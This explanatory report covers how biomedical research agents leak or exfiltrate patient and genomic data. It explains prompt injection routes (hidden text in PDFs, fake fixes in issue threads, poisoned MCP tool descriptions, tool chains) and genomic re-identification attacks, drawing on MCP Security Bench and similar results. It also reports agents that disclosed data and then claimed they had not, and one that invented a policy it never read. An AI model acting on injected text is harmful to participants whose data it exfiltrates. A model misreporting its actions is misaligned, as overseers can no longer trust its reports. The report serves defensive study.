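# Data leakage and exfiltration by AI agents with external API access in biomedical research

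## Research agents, their data and their outside connections

A biomedical research agent is a language model that plans and carries out research steps by calling tools and running code. Given a question and a folder of data, it can search the literature, write and run an analysis script, read the output and choose what to try next. The data often come from patients or research volunteers. Many of the tools are services run by other organizations, such as a hosted language model, a public database or a search engine. The agent can send data from the folder to these services, either as a normal part of its work or because an attacker has arranged it. It can also use its connections to get into systems it has no permission to enter.

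Laboratories already use such agents widely. A prototype of Biomni, which began at Stanford University, was running in more than 10,000 laboratories by July 2026, according to the university's *Meet Biomni* (2026). Google's Co-Scientist is a group of agents, running on the Gemini model, that propose, criticise and refine hypotheses. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* reports drug combinations for acute myeloid leukaemia that laboratory tests supported. *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the research organisation FutureHouse that both proposes experiments and analyses their data. A paper on OpenScientist, an open-source agent, appeared in *Nature Medicine* in November 2026. The agent's results include a model that predicts survival from proteins in the blood, according to Frontier's *An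 open agentic AI co-scientist for clinical and biomedical discovery* (2026).

Research agents often analyse biomedical data well. *BioStudyBench* (Li, Karim and Gensbigler, 2026) gave eight models 25 questions from biomedical studies that first appeared between July and September 2026, with each agent finding and downloading the data itself. The best models matched the published finding 94.7% of the time. Runs averaged between 42 and 117 turns, depending on the model, far more than most researchers would want to check one by one. All the data were public, but laboratories with restricted data have the same reasons to want this help.

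### An invented study

A hypothetical university laboratory studying a rare inherited disease holds exomes from 150 participants in the United States. An exome is the small, protein-coding part of a person's genome, where researchers often look for the cause of a rare disease. The exomes are controlled-access data, which a repository released only to approved users under a signed agreement. They are also de-identified, meaning that names and other direct identifiers have been removed, though the records may still be traceable to a person. A table lists each participant's age, sex and clinical features next to a code number.

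The laboratory runs a research agent on a university server. The agent can search the literature and run any code it writes in a Python shell. It can also call an outside variant-annotation API, a web service that takes a genetic variant and returns what is known about its effects. The agent's language model is hosted on a company's computers.

The laboratory is invented, but the work is plausible. In *Biomni*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave their agent a prompt listing one patient's clinical features and a set of candidate genes, and the agent had to name the gene responsible. The published version matched senior scientists on rare-disease diagnosis, according to epocrates' *Stanford open-source AI agent runs biomedical lab research* (2026).

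### From question to result

The researcher types a goal, such as finding the variants most likely to cause the disease in these participants. A program around the model, called the harness, sends the model this goal and a description of each available tool. The model replies with a plan. It then writes a tool call, which is a request to a program or service with arguments the model chose. Here the call might contain Python code that opens the 150 variant files and keeps only the rare variants that alter a protein.

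Because the model cannot run the code itself, the harness runs it and adds the printed output to the model's context, the text that the model receives before its next step. The output might show that a few hundred variants remain. The model then revises the plan and writes a call to the annotation service, whose response is also added to the context. A literature search on the most likely genes follows, and the cycle continues until the model writes a report. Ahn (2026), in *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?*, distinguishes agents by this cycle of goal, plan, action, observation and revision, and excludes systems that merely give long or fluent answers.

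Data can leave the laboratory when the harness adds a script's output to the model's context. The model runs on a company's computers, so the harness sends the output there, and commonly sends it again at every later step because it resends the accumulated text. The company receives what the code prints rather than the variant files themselves. That may be just a count, but if a script prints the first rows of the clinical table, the company receives those participants' records.

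Biomni follows the same loop but writes code for every step, whereas some agents can only supply inputs to fixed functions. Huang and colleagues count it as an advantage that one script can combine database calls with operations on raw data, inside loops and conditions. They found that Biomni took between 6 and 24 steps on a typical task. This flexibility makes the agent harder to supervise, since a single tool call can open a participant's file and contact an outside service. According to Stanford HAI's *Stanford Scientists Build an AI Lab Partner* (2026), a scientist can review the plan and step in at any time. However, a line in a plan such as "annotate the remaining variants" does not specify which fields the code will send.

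Systems with several agents add another route for leaks. In *Rethinking the AI Scientist*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built with separate agents for planning, data analysis and literature search, all of which share a persistent state. In such a design, information the analysis agent recorded about a participant could reach an agent that searches the web.

### What the agent can read

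Health records are the broadest category and include diagnoses, laboratory results, clinicians' notes and readings from wearable devices. One researcher gave Biomni 458 spreadsheets of glucose and body-temperature readings from 30 people and asked an open question about patterns in them. Hospital data sets can be much larger. In *LeakBench*, Bao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used de-identified records of 1.94 million admissions to 14 Chinese hospitals. They ran every analysis of these records in hospital-governed environments and released only aggregate results. That arrangement resembles a secure research environment, a platform where approved researchers analyse data in place instead of downloading it.

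Unlike most other records, genomic data stay informative for life. A patient can't change their genome as they could an address or a password, and relatives share parts of it. The clinical features of a rare disease are also unusual, so a variant and a short description together may match very few people. Removing names therefore protects these 150 participants less than it would protect 150 people with high blood pressure.

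Agents also read sensitive material that isn't about patients, such as unpublished hypotheses and credentials. If a laboratory suspects that a particular gene is involved in a disease, an agent that searches for the two together reveals the idea to whoever runs the search engine. Credentials are easy to overlook because people rarely think of them as research data. The setup instructions for Biomni recommend keeping the API keys for hosted models in a plain text file in the project directory. They also warn that the software runs model-written code with full system privileges and that the agent can access files, the network and system commands, and they advise using an isolated environment for production work. (The warning applies to a release that the developers froze in April 2025; the current web platform differs.) On a default installation, code that the model writes can therefore open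 the file of keys. A leaked key may do more damage than a leaked row of data, since it can give access to everything its owner can access.

### Where its requests go

The hosted model is the busiest connection because the agent calls it at every step of its loop. Nearly all published systems use one. *Streamline automated biomedical discoveries with agentic bioinformatics* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) lists nine single-agent systems, eight of them with a GPT-4 or Claude model, which outside companies run. The ninth, AutoBA, works with several models.

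Running the model in-house does not necessarily close this connection. Biomni's developers offer their own model, Biomni-R0, which a laboratory can run on a local server. But Biomni's database functions also use a language model to turn plain-language questions into formal queries, and a separate setting controls which model they use. The recommended configuration uses the local model for the agent's reasoning and the usual commercial provider for the database queries. A laboratory that followed the instructions exactly could therefore still send its questions about variants to an outside company while believing that everything stayed in-house.

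Annotation and reference databases receive narrower requests, though these often reveal a lot. Biomni draws on 59 databases. It queries the large ones, such as ClinVar, a public archive of genetic variants and their links to disease, over the web. It downloads the ones without a web interface and searches them locally, which sends nothing out. The scientific question may be identical in both cases, so some outside requests are convenient rather than necessary. In the invented study, the variants themselves go to an outside annotation service.

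Literature search covers more than papers. The agents in BioStudyBench could query PubMed and Europe PMC for articles, GEO for gene-expression data, ClinicalTrials.gov for trial records and Zenodo for deposited files, among others. Biomni's runs also included Google searches. A search sends the query to an outside service and brings pages written by strangers into the agent's context.

Package and code repositories supply the software that the agent's scripts depend on, and the main danger is that this software contains malicious code. PyPI (2026), the main public repository for Python packages, reported that attackers had injected malware into two established packages, litellm and telnyx. The malware ran on installation, collected credentials and files, and sent them to a remote address. Many programs use litellm to call hosted models, so an agent's server is likely to have it. Such attacks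 are becoming more common. Scientific Python, a community that publishes guidance for research software, puts the volume of malicious packages in the first half of 2026 at 4.5 times that of all of 2025.

The remaining connections increasingly go through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that agents use to find and call outside tools and data sources. An MCP server describes each tool with a name, a plain-language description and a list of parameters. The harness passes these to the model, which uses them to write its calls. Biomni can load outside MCP servers from a configuration file, and it can also serve as a tool for other agents. A vendor's catalogue entry, Scalekit's *Biomni MCP*, lists ten MCP tools. One creates a project with its own drive for uploaded files, and its description includes an instruction to do so only "when the user explicitly asks for a new one".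 This instruction is harmless, but it shows that whoever runs an MCP server not only receives the arguments the model sends but also supplies text that steers the model.

### Two meanings of "data leakage"

In machine learning, "data leakage" usually means that a model is built or tested using information that should not be available, which inflates its score. The standard case is an evaluation contaminated by test answers. In a related case from LeakBench, an agent running GPT-6 Astra predicted hospital deaths using information recorded after the moment of prediction. It did this in all ten unconstrained runs, but in none of ten runs with an explicit rule against it.

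Research participants worry instead about disclosure, which is sensitive data reaching anyone not permitted to have it, by accident or design. From here on, "data leakage" means only disclosure. Either problem can easily occur without the other. An agent can spoil an evaluation on a computer with no network connection, and it can disclose a participant's record during an analysis that is otherwise flawless.

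The vocabulary is confusing partly because the same safeguard can serve both purposes. Li and colleagues list "leakage controls" for BioStudyBench, meaning measures that keep the published answers away from the agent. One control lets the agent's shell contact only approved public data hosts. A hospital might impose the same restriction to keep its records from leaving. Unlike the benchmark's designers, it would also need to ask whether an approved host could itself receive a patient's data.

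### Three ways data can go wrong

An agent can disclose data during ordinary work, without an attacker. The laboratory's agent may send a participant's variants to the annotation service as part of its task, or print a few clinical rows to check the column names, which sends them to the company that hosts the model. Either event counts as disclosure if the data agreement doesn't permit the recipient to have the data, however well the recipient protects it.

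Exfiltration is disclosure that someone deliberately causes by making a system send data out. For example, an attacker might plant text in a web page or code repository to make any agent that reads it upload the files in its working directory. If the laboratory's agent treats the text as an instruction, that is prompt injection. The malware in the PyPI incident also sent data out, but it did so without influencing a model, so resistance to planted text would not have stopped it.

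In unauthorised access to other people's systems, the agent is the intruder. Suppose the laboratory's agent needs a comparison group, the repository refuses its request for a second data set, and the agent tries a colleague's credentials that it found on the server. The people exposed are those in the second data set, who may have no connection with the laboratory. The 150 participants' data has not been sent anywhere, but the laboratory may have broken into a system without anyone there deciding to.

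## Disclosure through ordinary tool calls

An agent's basic loop does not check whether the recipient of a tool call is allowed to receive the data it contains. In the hypothetical study, the 150 participants' records can therefore leave the laboratory through at least eight channels used in normal work.

### Eight channels

The agent discloses the most data through its prompts to the hosted model, which include whatever its scripts have printed so far. The laboratory has little control over what the hosting company does with that text. Hosting systems often keep a snapshot of a conversation in memory to save computation. Aroua, Kammoun and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models*, warn that such snapshots can reveal entire clinical notes to unauthorised staff during debugging.

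API arguments are narrower, but the model decides what goes in them. A variant-annotation service needs only a position in the genome and the change found there. If the service also accepts a free-text note, the model may add the participant's age and symptoms, since extra context often improves an answer. Sending one participant's variants as a batch also reveals that a single person carries all of them. Shuffling them among the variants of the other 149 participants would avoid revealing this.

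Search queries disclose data in plain language. An agent looking for similar cases might search for a teenage girl with hearing loss, seizures and a variant in a named gene, which amounts to a short case report. Unpublished ideas can also leak gradually. Kotevska, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence*, point out that a series of messages can reveal an institution's objective even if each message looks innocuous. For example, twenty searches about genes in the same pathway reveal much more about a project than a single search about one gene.

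Error reports can disclose data and are easy to overlook. If a script expects a number in the age column and finds "41 (twin)", Python's error message quotes that entry, and the harness passes the message to the model. Some software also sends crash reports to its developers. A trace, the step-by-step log of an agent's run, can contain all of this and everything else the agent read. Laboratories have good reasons to keep traces, but Kotevska and colleagues note that an audit log becomes a disclosure channel if someone copies it into a general analytics system.

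Some harnesses give an agent stored memory by saving its notes for later sessions. A note about a participant in one project could then appear in another project, whose members never signed the data agreement. Aroua and colleagues describe a clinical version of this problem, in which a shared assistant reveals one patient's information during work on another patient. Notes can also remain after the laboratory has deleted the original files.

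Agents that divide work between them often exchange messages. *Ethical issues in multi-agent AI systems for healthcare* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists frequent sharing of patient data between agents among the main privacy risks of such systems. Data in a message reaches another company if the receiving agent uses that company's model, but it reaches no new party if both agents run on the same server and use the same hosted model.

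Pushing code to a repository can also upload data. A computational notebook usually stores the output of each script next to the code, so a notebook that once displayed five rows of the clinical table still contains them. An agent that tidies up a project and publishes the code may publish those rows too. Researchers have made this mistake themselves, posting files from UK Biobank, a large British health study, on GitHub.

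Finally, data can leak through an agent that the institution doesn't know about. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports a survey of 250 health security and AI officials, 72% of whom said that AI tools or agents were going into use without formal IT approval. The survey was for Imprivata, which sells digital security and so benefits from alarming answers. One such leak occurred in 2024, when an Otter meeting agent joined a meeting of hospital physicians in Ontario through a recurring calendar invitation. It transcribed their discussion of seven patients and emailed a summary to all 65 people on the invitation, some of whom no longer worked at the hospital. A laboratory could lose data the same way even if its own research agent were secure.

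### What a clean final answer can hide

A researcher who reads only the agent's report will miss most of these channels. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) measured how much such a reader would miss, using 1,000 tasks in healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. Each task typically came with 29 sensitive fields, of which the agent needed about three. An agent that books appointments, for instance, needs the patient's name and preferred times but not the diagnosis. The benchmark counts a leak whenever an unneeded field appears in a channel, even in paraphrase. Five models did each task both as a single agent and as a pair, with one agent delegating work to the other.

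The pairs leaked in 27.2% of their final outputs and in 68.8% of their messages to each other. Single agents did worse on final outputs, at 43.2%. Dividing the work thus made the answers cleaner while exposing more data overall. In 41.7% of runs the final output was clean although the agents had shared unnecessary data internally, and in healthcare this figure rose to 62.4%. Every model showed the same gap:

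| Model | Runs with a leak in the final output | Runs with a leak between agents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.3% | 28.1% |
| GPT-4o | 17.2% | 76.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.9% | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 41.2% | 75.3% |
| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 96.2% |

These models date from 2024, and current ones may disclose less. But the gap probably arises because agents tend to pass on their full context when they delegate a task, a tendency less tied to any particular model.

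Half of the tasks included an attack, but attacks explain little of the result. In the tasks without one, 69.3% of runs still leaked between agents. A smaller test of four popular agent frameworks, also without attacks, found rates of 28% to 35%. El Yagoubi and colleagues attribute the difference to the attacks in the main test, but that doesn't fit well with the 69.3% rate in tasks without attacks. A different mix of tasks seems a better explanation, which suggests that the exact percentages may not hold in a new setting.

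For a laboratory, the results on tool calls may matter more than those on messages, because many tool calls go to outside services. In a sample of 100 tasks per model, agents put unnecessary sensitive data into tool arguments in 62% to 86% of cases. Logs contained such data even more often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked data in 74% of tool arguments and 85% of logs, because the logs recorded its reasoning about data that it then decided not to send.

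Much of what AgentLeak counts as leakage is oversharing between trusted agents, which isn't disclosure in the sense used here. El Yagoubi and colleagues say such sharing breaks a data minimization rule and raises the risk of a breach, but isn't itself a breach. Their results are best read as a measure of how much surplus data is circulating and could reach an outsider if one of the agents, tools or logs belongs to someone else. Software that searches for the format of a diagnostic code or identity number would miss most of the leaks, because about 82% were paraphrases, such as a statement that a patient is being treated for diabetes.

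### Twelve routine tasks

The Singapore and Korea AI Safety Institutes, two public bodies that test AI systems, evaluated agents on complete tasks with no attacker (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*). Each institute designed six tasks and ran all twelve on its own software. The tasks included welcoming new employees, arranging meetings, handling refunds, booking flights and moving code into a public repository. The agents accessed files, databases and email through MCP servers. None of the tasks was biomedical, but several required the same judgement about who may see what that biomedical work does.

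Baek and colleagues sort the risks into five categories, which apply easily to the invented study. Data awareness means recognising that something is sensitive in itself, such as an API key in a configuration file. Audience awareness means recognising that a table suitable for the laboratory may be unsuitable for an outside collaborator. Policy compliance means following explicit rules, such as those in the data agreement. Data minimisation means reading and sharing no more than the task needs, and access-boundary awareness means staying out of files and systems unrelated to the task.

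Each institute ran three large models, two closed and one with downloadable weights, ten times on each task, which makes 720 runs. The models were identified only by anonymous labels. A fourth model played the human user and, as judge, scored each run against 5 to 15 specific yes-or-no criteria, such as whether any email contained an API key. The judge read the tool calls as well as the agent's final message, so it could catch disclosures the agent never mentioned. If an agent never sent the email in question, the judge marked the criterion as not applicable, so that failing the task wouldn't count as being safe. Human reviewers checked a tenth of the runs and agreed with the judge on 99.3% of criteria in Singapore's runs and 95.6% in Korea's.

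Adding up the two institutes' figures gives the following results for the 703 runs that finished within the limits:

| Model | Met every correctness criterion | Met every safety criterion | Met both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (closed) | 55% | 49% | 18% |
| B (closed) | 58% | 79% | 40% |
| C (open weights) | 52% | 45% | 22% |

Only about 27% of all these runs were fully correct and fully safe. Agents met between 80% and 100% of the individual safety criteria, depending on the model, the tasks and the institute. The typical failed run was competent apart from one or two mistakes, but in a laboratory with patient data, a single mistake may be enough to disclose a record.

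Agents could complete a task correctly and still handle its data unsafely. In one task, a pushy customer asked about a late delivery and demanded supplier details that the agent was not allowed to give. In Singapore's runs, models A and C met every correctness criterion, yet none of their runs was fully safe. Another task was to move software settings from a private repository to a public one without the passwords and server addresses. In Korea's runs, models A and B completed the move perfectly, but no model was fully safe in more than one run out of ten.

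The agents generally recognised obvious secrets such as passwords, but had more trouble when sensitivity depended on context, for example when they turned internal support tickets into a public help page. Most biomedical data is of this second kind. A participant's age or a line of genetic code doesn't look like a secret, and whether the agent may send it depends on an agreement that may not be in the folder.

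The agent's own account of what it did is also unreliable. In one refund task, an agent noted that it must not tell the customer about internal risk flags, included them in its message anyway, and then reported that it had not revealed them. In an earlier round of tests, described in the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026), an agent failed to open the file with the data-sharing policy, said that it had read it, and followed a policy that it had made up. A laboratory therefore has to check the agent's tool calls to find out whether it disclosed anything.

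The exact rates should be treated with some caution because the two institutes got different scores when they ran the same models on the same tasks. On the tasks from Singapore, for instance, model B was fully correct in 58% of Singapore's runs but 35% of Korea's. The models are also anonymous, so readers cannot tell how they compare with the best current ones.

### How much a variant reveals

The harm from a disclosure depends partly on whether the recipient can work out whose data it is. For genetic variants, a rough estimate counts bits of information, each of which halves the number of people who could be the source. Singling out one person among about 8.2 billion takes about 33 bits, since log₂(8.2 billion) ≈ 33.

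Take a common variant with an allele frequency of 0.5, which means that half of all copies of that stretch of DNA carry it. Everyone has two copies. A quarter of people therefore have the variant on neither copy, half have it on one and a quarter have it on both. Learning that someone has it on one copy halves the candidates, which is worth 1 bit. Either of the other two answers leaves a quarter of the candidates, which is worth 2 bits. The average is

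½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits.

At 1.5 bits each, about 22 such variants reach 33 bits.

Identifying a person takes far fewer rare variants than common ones. If 1 person in 100,000 carries a variant, learning that someone carries it provides log₂(100,000), or about 16.6 bits, of information. Two such variants provide 33.2 bits. In a world population of 8.2 billion, an average of only 0.82 people would carry both by chance.

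An annotation request usually contains less information than in the first calculation, because it needn't include how many copies of a variant the person has. Three quarters of people have at least one copy of a variant with a frequency of 0.5. Learning only that someone is among them provides about 0.4 bits, so it would take about 80 such variants to single out a person. This doesn't help the invented study much, because its agent discards the common variants first and sends the annotation service the rare ones that identify people.

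The calculation also assumes that the variants are independent. Variants close together on a chromosome are usually inherited together, so a second one adds little information. Rare variants cluster in families and in particular populations, and two of them may well occur in the same few hundred people. The figure of 22 is also an average. Someone with exactly one copy of each of the 22 variants would reveal only 22 bits, which leaves about 2,000 candidates. The recipient must also know that all the variants come from one person, as it would if the agent sent them in one batch.

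A recipient that already has other information about a person needs fewer bits to identify them. If it knows that the data came from one of the 150 participants, it needs only log₂(150), or about 7.2 bits, to tell which one. Five common variants would be enough on average, as would a single rare variant that no other participant carries.

To name a person whom the variants single out, the recipient needs something to compare the variants with, such as a genome or medical record that has a name attached. According to *Computational tools for genomic data de-identification*, a small number of single-letter variants was enough in experiments to match a known person to their own data in a supposedly anonymous collection.

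### The attack on genomic beacons

A well-known attack on genomic beacons shows what someone with a matching genome can learn from yes-or-no answers. A beacon is a web service that reports only whether its data contain a particular variant. Researchers use beacons to find out which institutions hold relevant data (Fiume, Cupak and colleagues, 2019, *Federated discovery and sharing of genomic data using Beacons*). The answers seem to identify nobody because they don't refer to any particular participant.

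In 2015 Suyash Shringarpure and Carlos Bustamante of Stanford University showed that a genomic beacon's yes-or-no answers can reveal whether a person is in its data. An attacker who has the person's genome asks the beacon about one variant after another. If the person is in the data, every answer should be yes, apart from sequencing errors; otherwise, some will be no. A statistical test then compares how well the two explanations fit the whole series of answers. The Register (2015) reported that in simulations, 5,000 queries were enough to identify someone in a beacon of 1,000 people. The method also worked on relatives and tolerated sequencing errors, according to ADLM's *Privacy Risks in Genome Sharing Network*.

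Later work made the attack more efficient by starting with the rarest variants. Oliveira, Sant'Ana and colleagues (2026), in *The Portuguese Beacon*, set out the mathematics. Let f be the variant's allele frequency and N the number of people in the beacon. If the target is not among them, the chance of a yes is

1 − (1 − f)²ᴺ,

which is the chance that at least one of the 2N copies in the beacon carries the variant. If the target is among them, and the attacker's version of the genome matches the beacon's, a yes is certain. For a variant that 1 person in 100,000 carries, f is about 1 in 200,000. In a beacon of 1,000 people, the chance of a yes without the target is then about 1%. A single yes is thus about 100 times likelier if the target is there, and two independent ones are about 10,000 times likelier. A variant with a frequency of 0.5 reveals nothing here, because the answer would be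 yes in either case.

The attacker learns that the genome's owner belongs to the group, but nothing new about the genome itself. If the group consists of people with a rare disease, membership reveals the owner's diagnosis.

The laboratory in the invented study doesn't run a beacon, but its agent may create something similar on another organisation's computers. If the agent sends every rare variant it finds in the 150 exomes to the annotation service, and the service logs the laboratory's requests, anyone with access to the log and a person's genome can check whether that person's rare variants appear in it. By the same formula, with N at 150, a variant that 1 person in 100,000 carries would appear by chance about 0.15% of the time. One match would be strong evidence that the person took part, and two would be close to conclusive, if the variants are independent and no close relative took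 part instead.

Beacons can limit what they disclose by rationing their answers. The Portuguese beacon gives each user a budget for each person in the data and withholds a variant if the answer would exceed that budget, although users can get around the limit by pooling their answers. A laboratory can't similarly limit what its requests disclose once another party has logged them.

### When a query identifies nobody

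The Global Alliance for Genomics and Health (GA4GH), which developed the beacon standard, welcomed the 2015 paper but stressed in *Beacon Project mitigates privacy risks while maximizing value of responsible data sharing* that the attacker must already know the genome in question. Fiume and colleagues add that a close relative's genome may be enough, but that obtaining either genome is arguably a worse breach of privacy than anything the beacon reveals. Similarly, an annotation request that contains only a position and a change identifies nobody, however rare the variant, if the recipient has no record to link it to. Most operators of annotation services presumably have no such records and no wish to look for them.

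The reply works best for a single variant sent without context. It is weaker for a long log, because whoever holds the log can keep it until a matching record appears. Participants' genomes won't change, and more people take consumer DNA tests every year. The matching record needn't be the participant's own. *Beacon Reconstruction Attack* cites research that identified people in genomic studies by inferring their surnames from the Y chromosome, using public genealogy databases.

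The agent may also link a variant to a patient by including personal details in its request. If it adds that the variant comes from a 14-year-old girl with seizures and hearing loss, a reader who knows the family may recognise her without seeing any of her genome. Her age and symptoms are the easiest parts of the request to leave out, because the service doesn't need them to look up a variant.

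## Injected instructions that make an agent send data out

The leaks described so far can all happen without an attacker, but someone who wants the laboratory's data can also cause a leak by writing text that the agent will read and act on.

### Why a model obeys text it should only read

Prompt injection works because a language model receives everything as one sequence of text. The harness joins the researcher's goal, the tool descriptions, the output of scripts and the pages from a search, and the model writes its next step from all of it. Special markers show where each part begins, and developers train models to give the user's words priority over those of a web page. But this priority is only a learned tendency, and a model may fail to apply it to wording unlike anything in its training.

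A database can receive a command through one channel and a customer's name through another, so nothing typed into the name field can run as a command. Language models have no equivalent safeguard. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, point out that a model cannot separate instructions from data by their syntax. So every channel that puts text into the context is a possible route for injection.

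An agent cannot ignore every instruction it reads. A competent agent follows a data dictionary's instruction to treat the value 99 as missing, and it runs the installation command given in a software package's documentation. It has to judge whether each instruction serves the researcher's goal, and an attacker can write one that seems to. For example, the attacker might claim that a repository needs a copy of the user's sample table for validation.

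### Three conditions for exfiltration

An agent can send private data to an attacker only if it has access to the data, reads text that the attacker could have written, and has a way to send something out. The programmer Simon Willison called this combination the "lethal trifecta" in 2025. If any one of the three is missing, injected text can't get the data out, but it may still spoil an analysis or delete files.

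All three hold in the invented study. The agent can open the exomes, the clinical table and any credentials on the server. It reads search results and responses from the annotation service. It can also run any code it writes, so it can contact any address on the internet unless the laboratory has restricted the server's network access. If the agent adds a participant's details to the end of a web address and fetches the page, whoever runs the site receives them.

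The attacker must also be able to read the data the agent sends. The agent's prompts disclose data to the company that hosts the model, and its PubMed searches do so to PubMed's operator, but an outsider normally sees neither. An attacker could read data that the agent posts to a public code repository, or to any other reputable service that lets anyone publish files.

The laboratory could remove any one of the conditions, at some cost to the research:

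- **Access to private data.** The agent could write its scripts using made-up records, and a researcher could run them on the real ones. This keeps much of the help with coding. But the agent could no longer look at real output and revise its plan, and made-up records rarely contain the oddities that break a script.
- **Exposure to untrusted text.** The laboratory would have to take away literature search, outside software documentation and any free text from the annotation service. The agent could still filter variants, but deciding which gene matters depends largely on what other people have published. Even then, the clinical table might contain comments typed at an outside clinic.
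- **A way to send.** The laboratory could download an annotation database and a collection of papers, and run the model on its own server. It would need storage and staff time, the downloads would go out of date, and the local model might be weaker than the hosted one.

Removing the agent's outgoing connection seems like the best option for this study, because the analysis itself doesn't need one. A compromise is to use two agents, one that searches the web without access to the data and one that analyses the data without a connection. Injected text could still reach the second agent through the first one's notes and distort its results, but the second agent couldn't send data out. This fails if the two agents share a memory, as they do in Weidener and colleagues' system.

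### Where hostile text gets in

Research agents read an unusual amount of material written by strangers. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (Feng and Liu, 2026) lists prompt injection and hostile retrieved documents among eight technical limitations of delegating research to agents.

Attackers can hide instructions in papers. A PDF can contain white text on a white background, which a person never sees but text-extraction software passes on to the agent. The attacker doesn't need to plant many papers. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş cite an experiment called PoisonedRAG, in which five malicious texts per question, hidden among millions of documents, were enough for a 90% success rate. That attack steered a model's answers and did not extract data, but it shows that hostile text only has to match the search to reach the model. This should be easier for a rare disease, since there may be only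 a dozen papers on the gene and a new preprint would appear near the top of the results.

Supplementary files get even less human attention than papers. A spreadsheet may have hidden columns, cell comments and thousands of rows that no reviewer looked at, but an agent's script may print any of them. Dataset descriptions are also free text, usually written by whoever deposited the data, and an agent reads them to decide which files to use.

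Anyone with an account can post in a repository's issues, the public discussion threads attached to a piece of software. An agent whose script fails will often search for the error message. An attacker can quote a common error in a thread and add a supposed fix, which the agent then finds just when it is looking for instructions to follow.

Tool responses can contain hostile text even if the tool's operator is honest, because many services pass on what other people have written. For example, the annotation service might return a comment from an outside contributor along with a variant's predicted effect.

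In tool poisoning, an attacker plants instructions in a tool's description or other metadata. The harness puts tool descriptions into the context before the agent searches for anything, so the model may act on a hostile description even if it never calls that tool. The researcher is unlikely to notice, since many programs display little more than the tool's name.

Tools that nobody has tampered with may also give an agent a way to send data out. In *Agent Smith in Action*, Zha, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for harmful combinations of ordinary tools within the same MCP server. In one example, a tool for running commands blocks a list of dangerous ones, but a second tool can write a blocked command into a file, which the first tool then runs. Another chain disclosed a local file by combining a browser tool's abilities to open a page, click and upload. The team checked 20 reported chains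 in a sandbox and confirmed 19. The last tool alone did not produce the effect in any of the 19, so a laboratory that reviews its tools one at a time could miss these chains.

### MCP Security Bench

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the most detailed test of these routes in *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*. They assumed an attacker who runs an MCP server and can plant text in outside documents, but can't control the model or the user's request. They altered 304 working tools from popular servers to make 405 attack tools, then combined these with 65 ordinary tasks and six attacker goals, such as changing a stored phone number, to make 2,000 test cases. The tools really ran, and an attack counted as successful if the files in the agent's workspace showed that it had achieved the attacker's goal.

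The attacks cover each stage of using a tool. While the agent is planning, a malicious tool may have nearly the same name as a genuine one, advertise itself as the best choice, or carry instructions in its description. When the agent writes the call, the tool may request a parameter it doesn't need. The response may then impersonate the user, report a false error with instructions for fixing it, or redirect the agent to another malicious tool. In retrieval injection, the tool is honest and the hostile text sits in a document it returns. Zhang and colleagues tested five of these methods alone and seven combinations, on ten models. The results for the five single attacks were:

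| Attack | Average success | Lowest and highest model | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the tool description | 20% | 0% to 67% | 49% |
| Unneeded parameter | 77% | 36% to 99% | 99% |
| Response that impersonates the user | 46% | 0.3% to 92% | 0.3% |
| False error message | 39% | 1% to 85% | 1% |
| Hostile text in a retrieved document | 20% | 0% to 75% | 30% |

The average attack rate across all twelve attack types was 40.35%. The paper's introduction mentions a peak of 75.83%, which doesn't match its main results. Model averages ranged from 20% for Llama 3.1 8B to 61% for DeepSeek-V3.1. Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable, because carrying out an attack also takes skill with tools. The two extremes fit this conclusion, but GPT-5 completed 84% of users' tasks under attack and had a below-average attack rate of 37%.

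GPT-5's results also show that a single score can mislead. It almost never followed hostile instructions in tool responses, but it followed those in tool descriptions about half the time. A laboratory that tested it only with fake error messages in tool responses would have concluded that it was nearly immune.

Several of the worked examples use a tampered version of a tool that looks up a paper's details in PubMed, and the user only asks for information about one paper. In one version, instructions in the tool's description lead the agent to open a file of personal information and copy a phone number to a location the attacker chose. In another, the tool's response is written to look like a new request from the user, and the agent changes the phone number in a file. A third version adds a parameter for the name of the model making the call, which the agent fills in. The tool can still return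 the correct details of the paper, so the user has no reason to suspect anything.

These examples fall well short of a theft of patient data. The personal details were invented, the copied phone number stayed in a local file, and only the model's name reached the attacker's tool. The three attack types that target the model's name include the most successful one, and without them the average success rate falls to about 35%.

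The result about the unneeded parameter may still matter most to the invented study. A model's name is harmless, and agents may have supplied it partly for that reason. But if a tampered annotation tool had a parameter for the patient's age and symptoms, an agent might well fill that in too, even if the tool contained no suspicious sentences.

### How common are tampered tools?

The 5.5% rate of tool poisoning reported in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) needs the most care, because it comes from a small sample. The abstract gives the rate after describing a study of 1,899 MCP servers, so it reads as though about 100 were affected. According to the full text, the team excluded servers with fewer than ten GitHub stars, drew 83 of the remaining 583 at random, and managed to scan 73. The scanner detected "potential" poisoning in four of them. With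 a sample this small, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 2% to 13%, even if the scanner made no mistakes.

The scanner, an early version of Invariant Labs' mcp-scan, probably missed many malicious servers. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) tested mcp-scan on 120 deliberately malicious servers built for the study, ten for each of twelve kinds of attack, and it flagged four. All four had poisoned tool descriptions, so the scanner did catch some of what it was looking for, but a clean result from it meant little.

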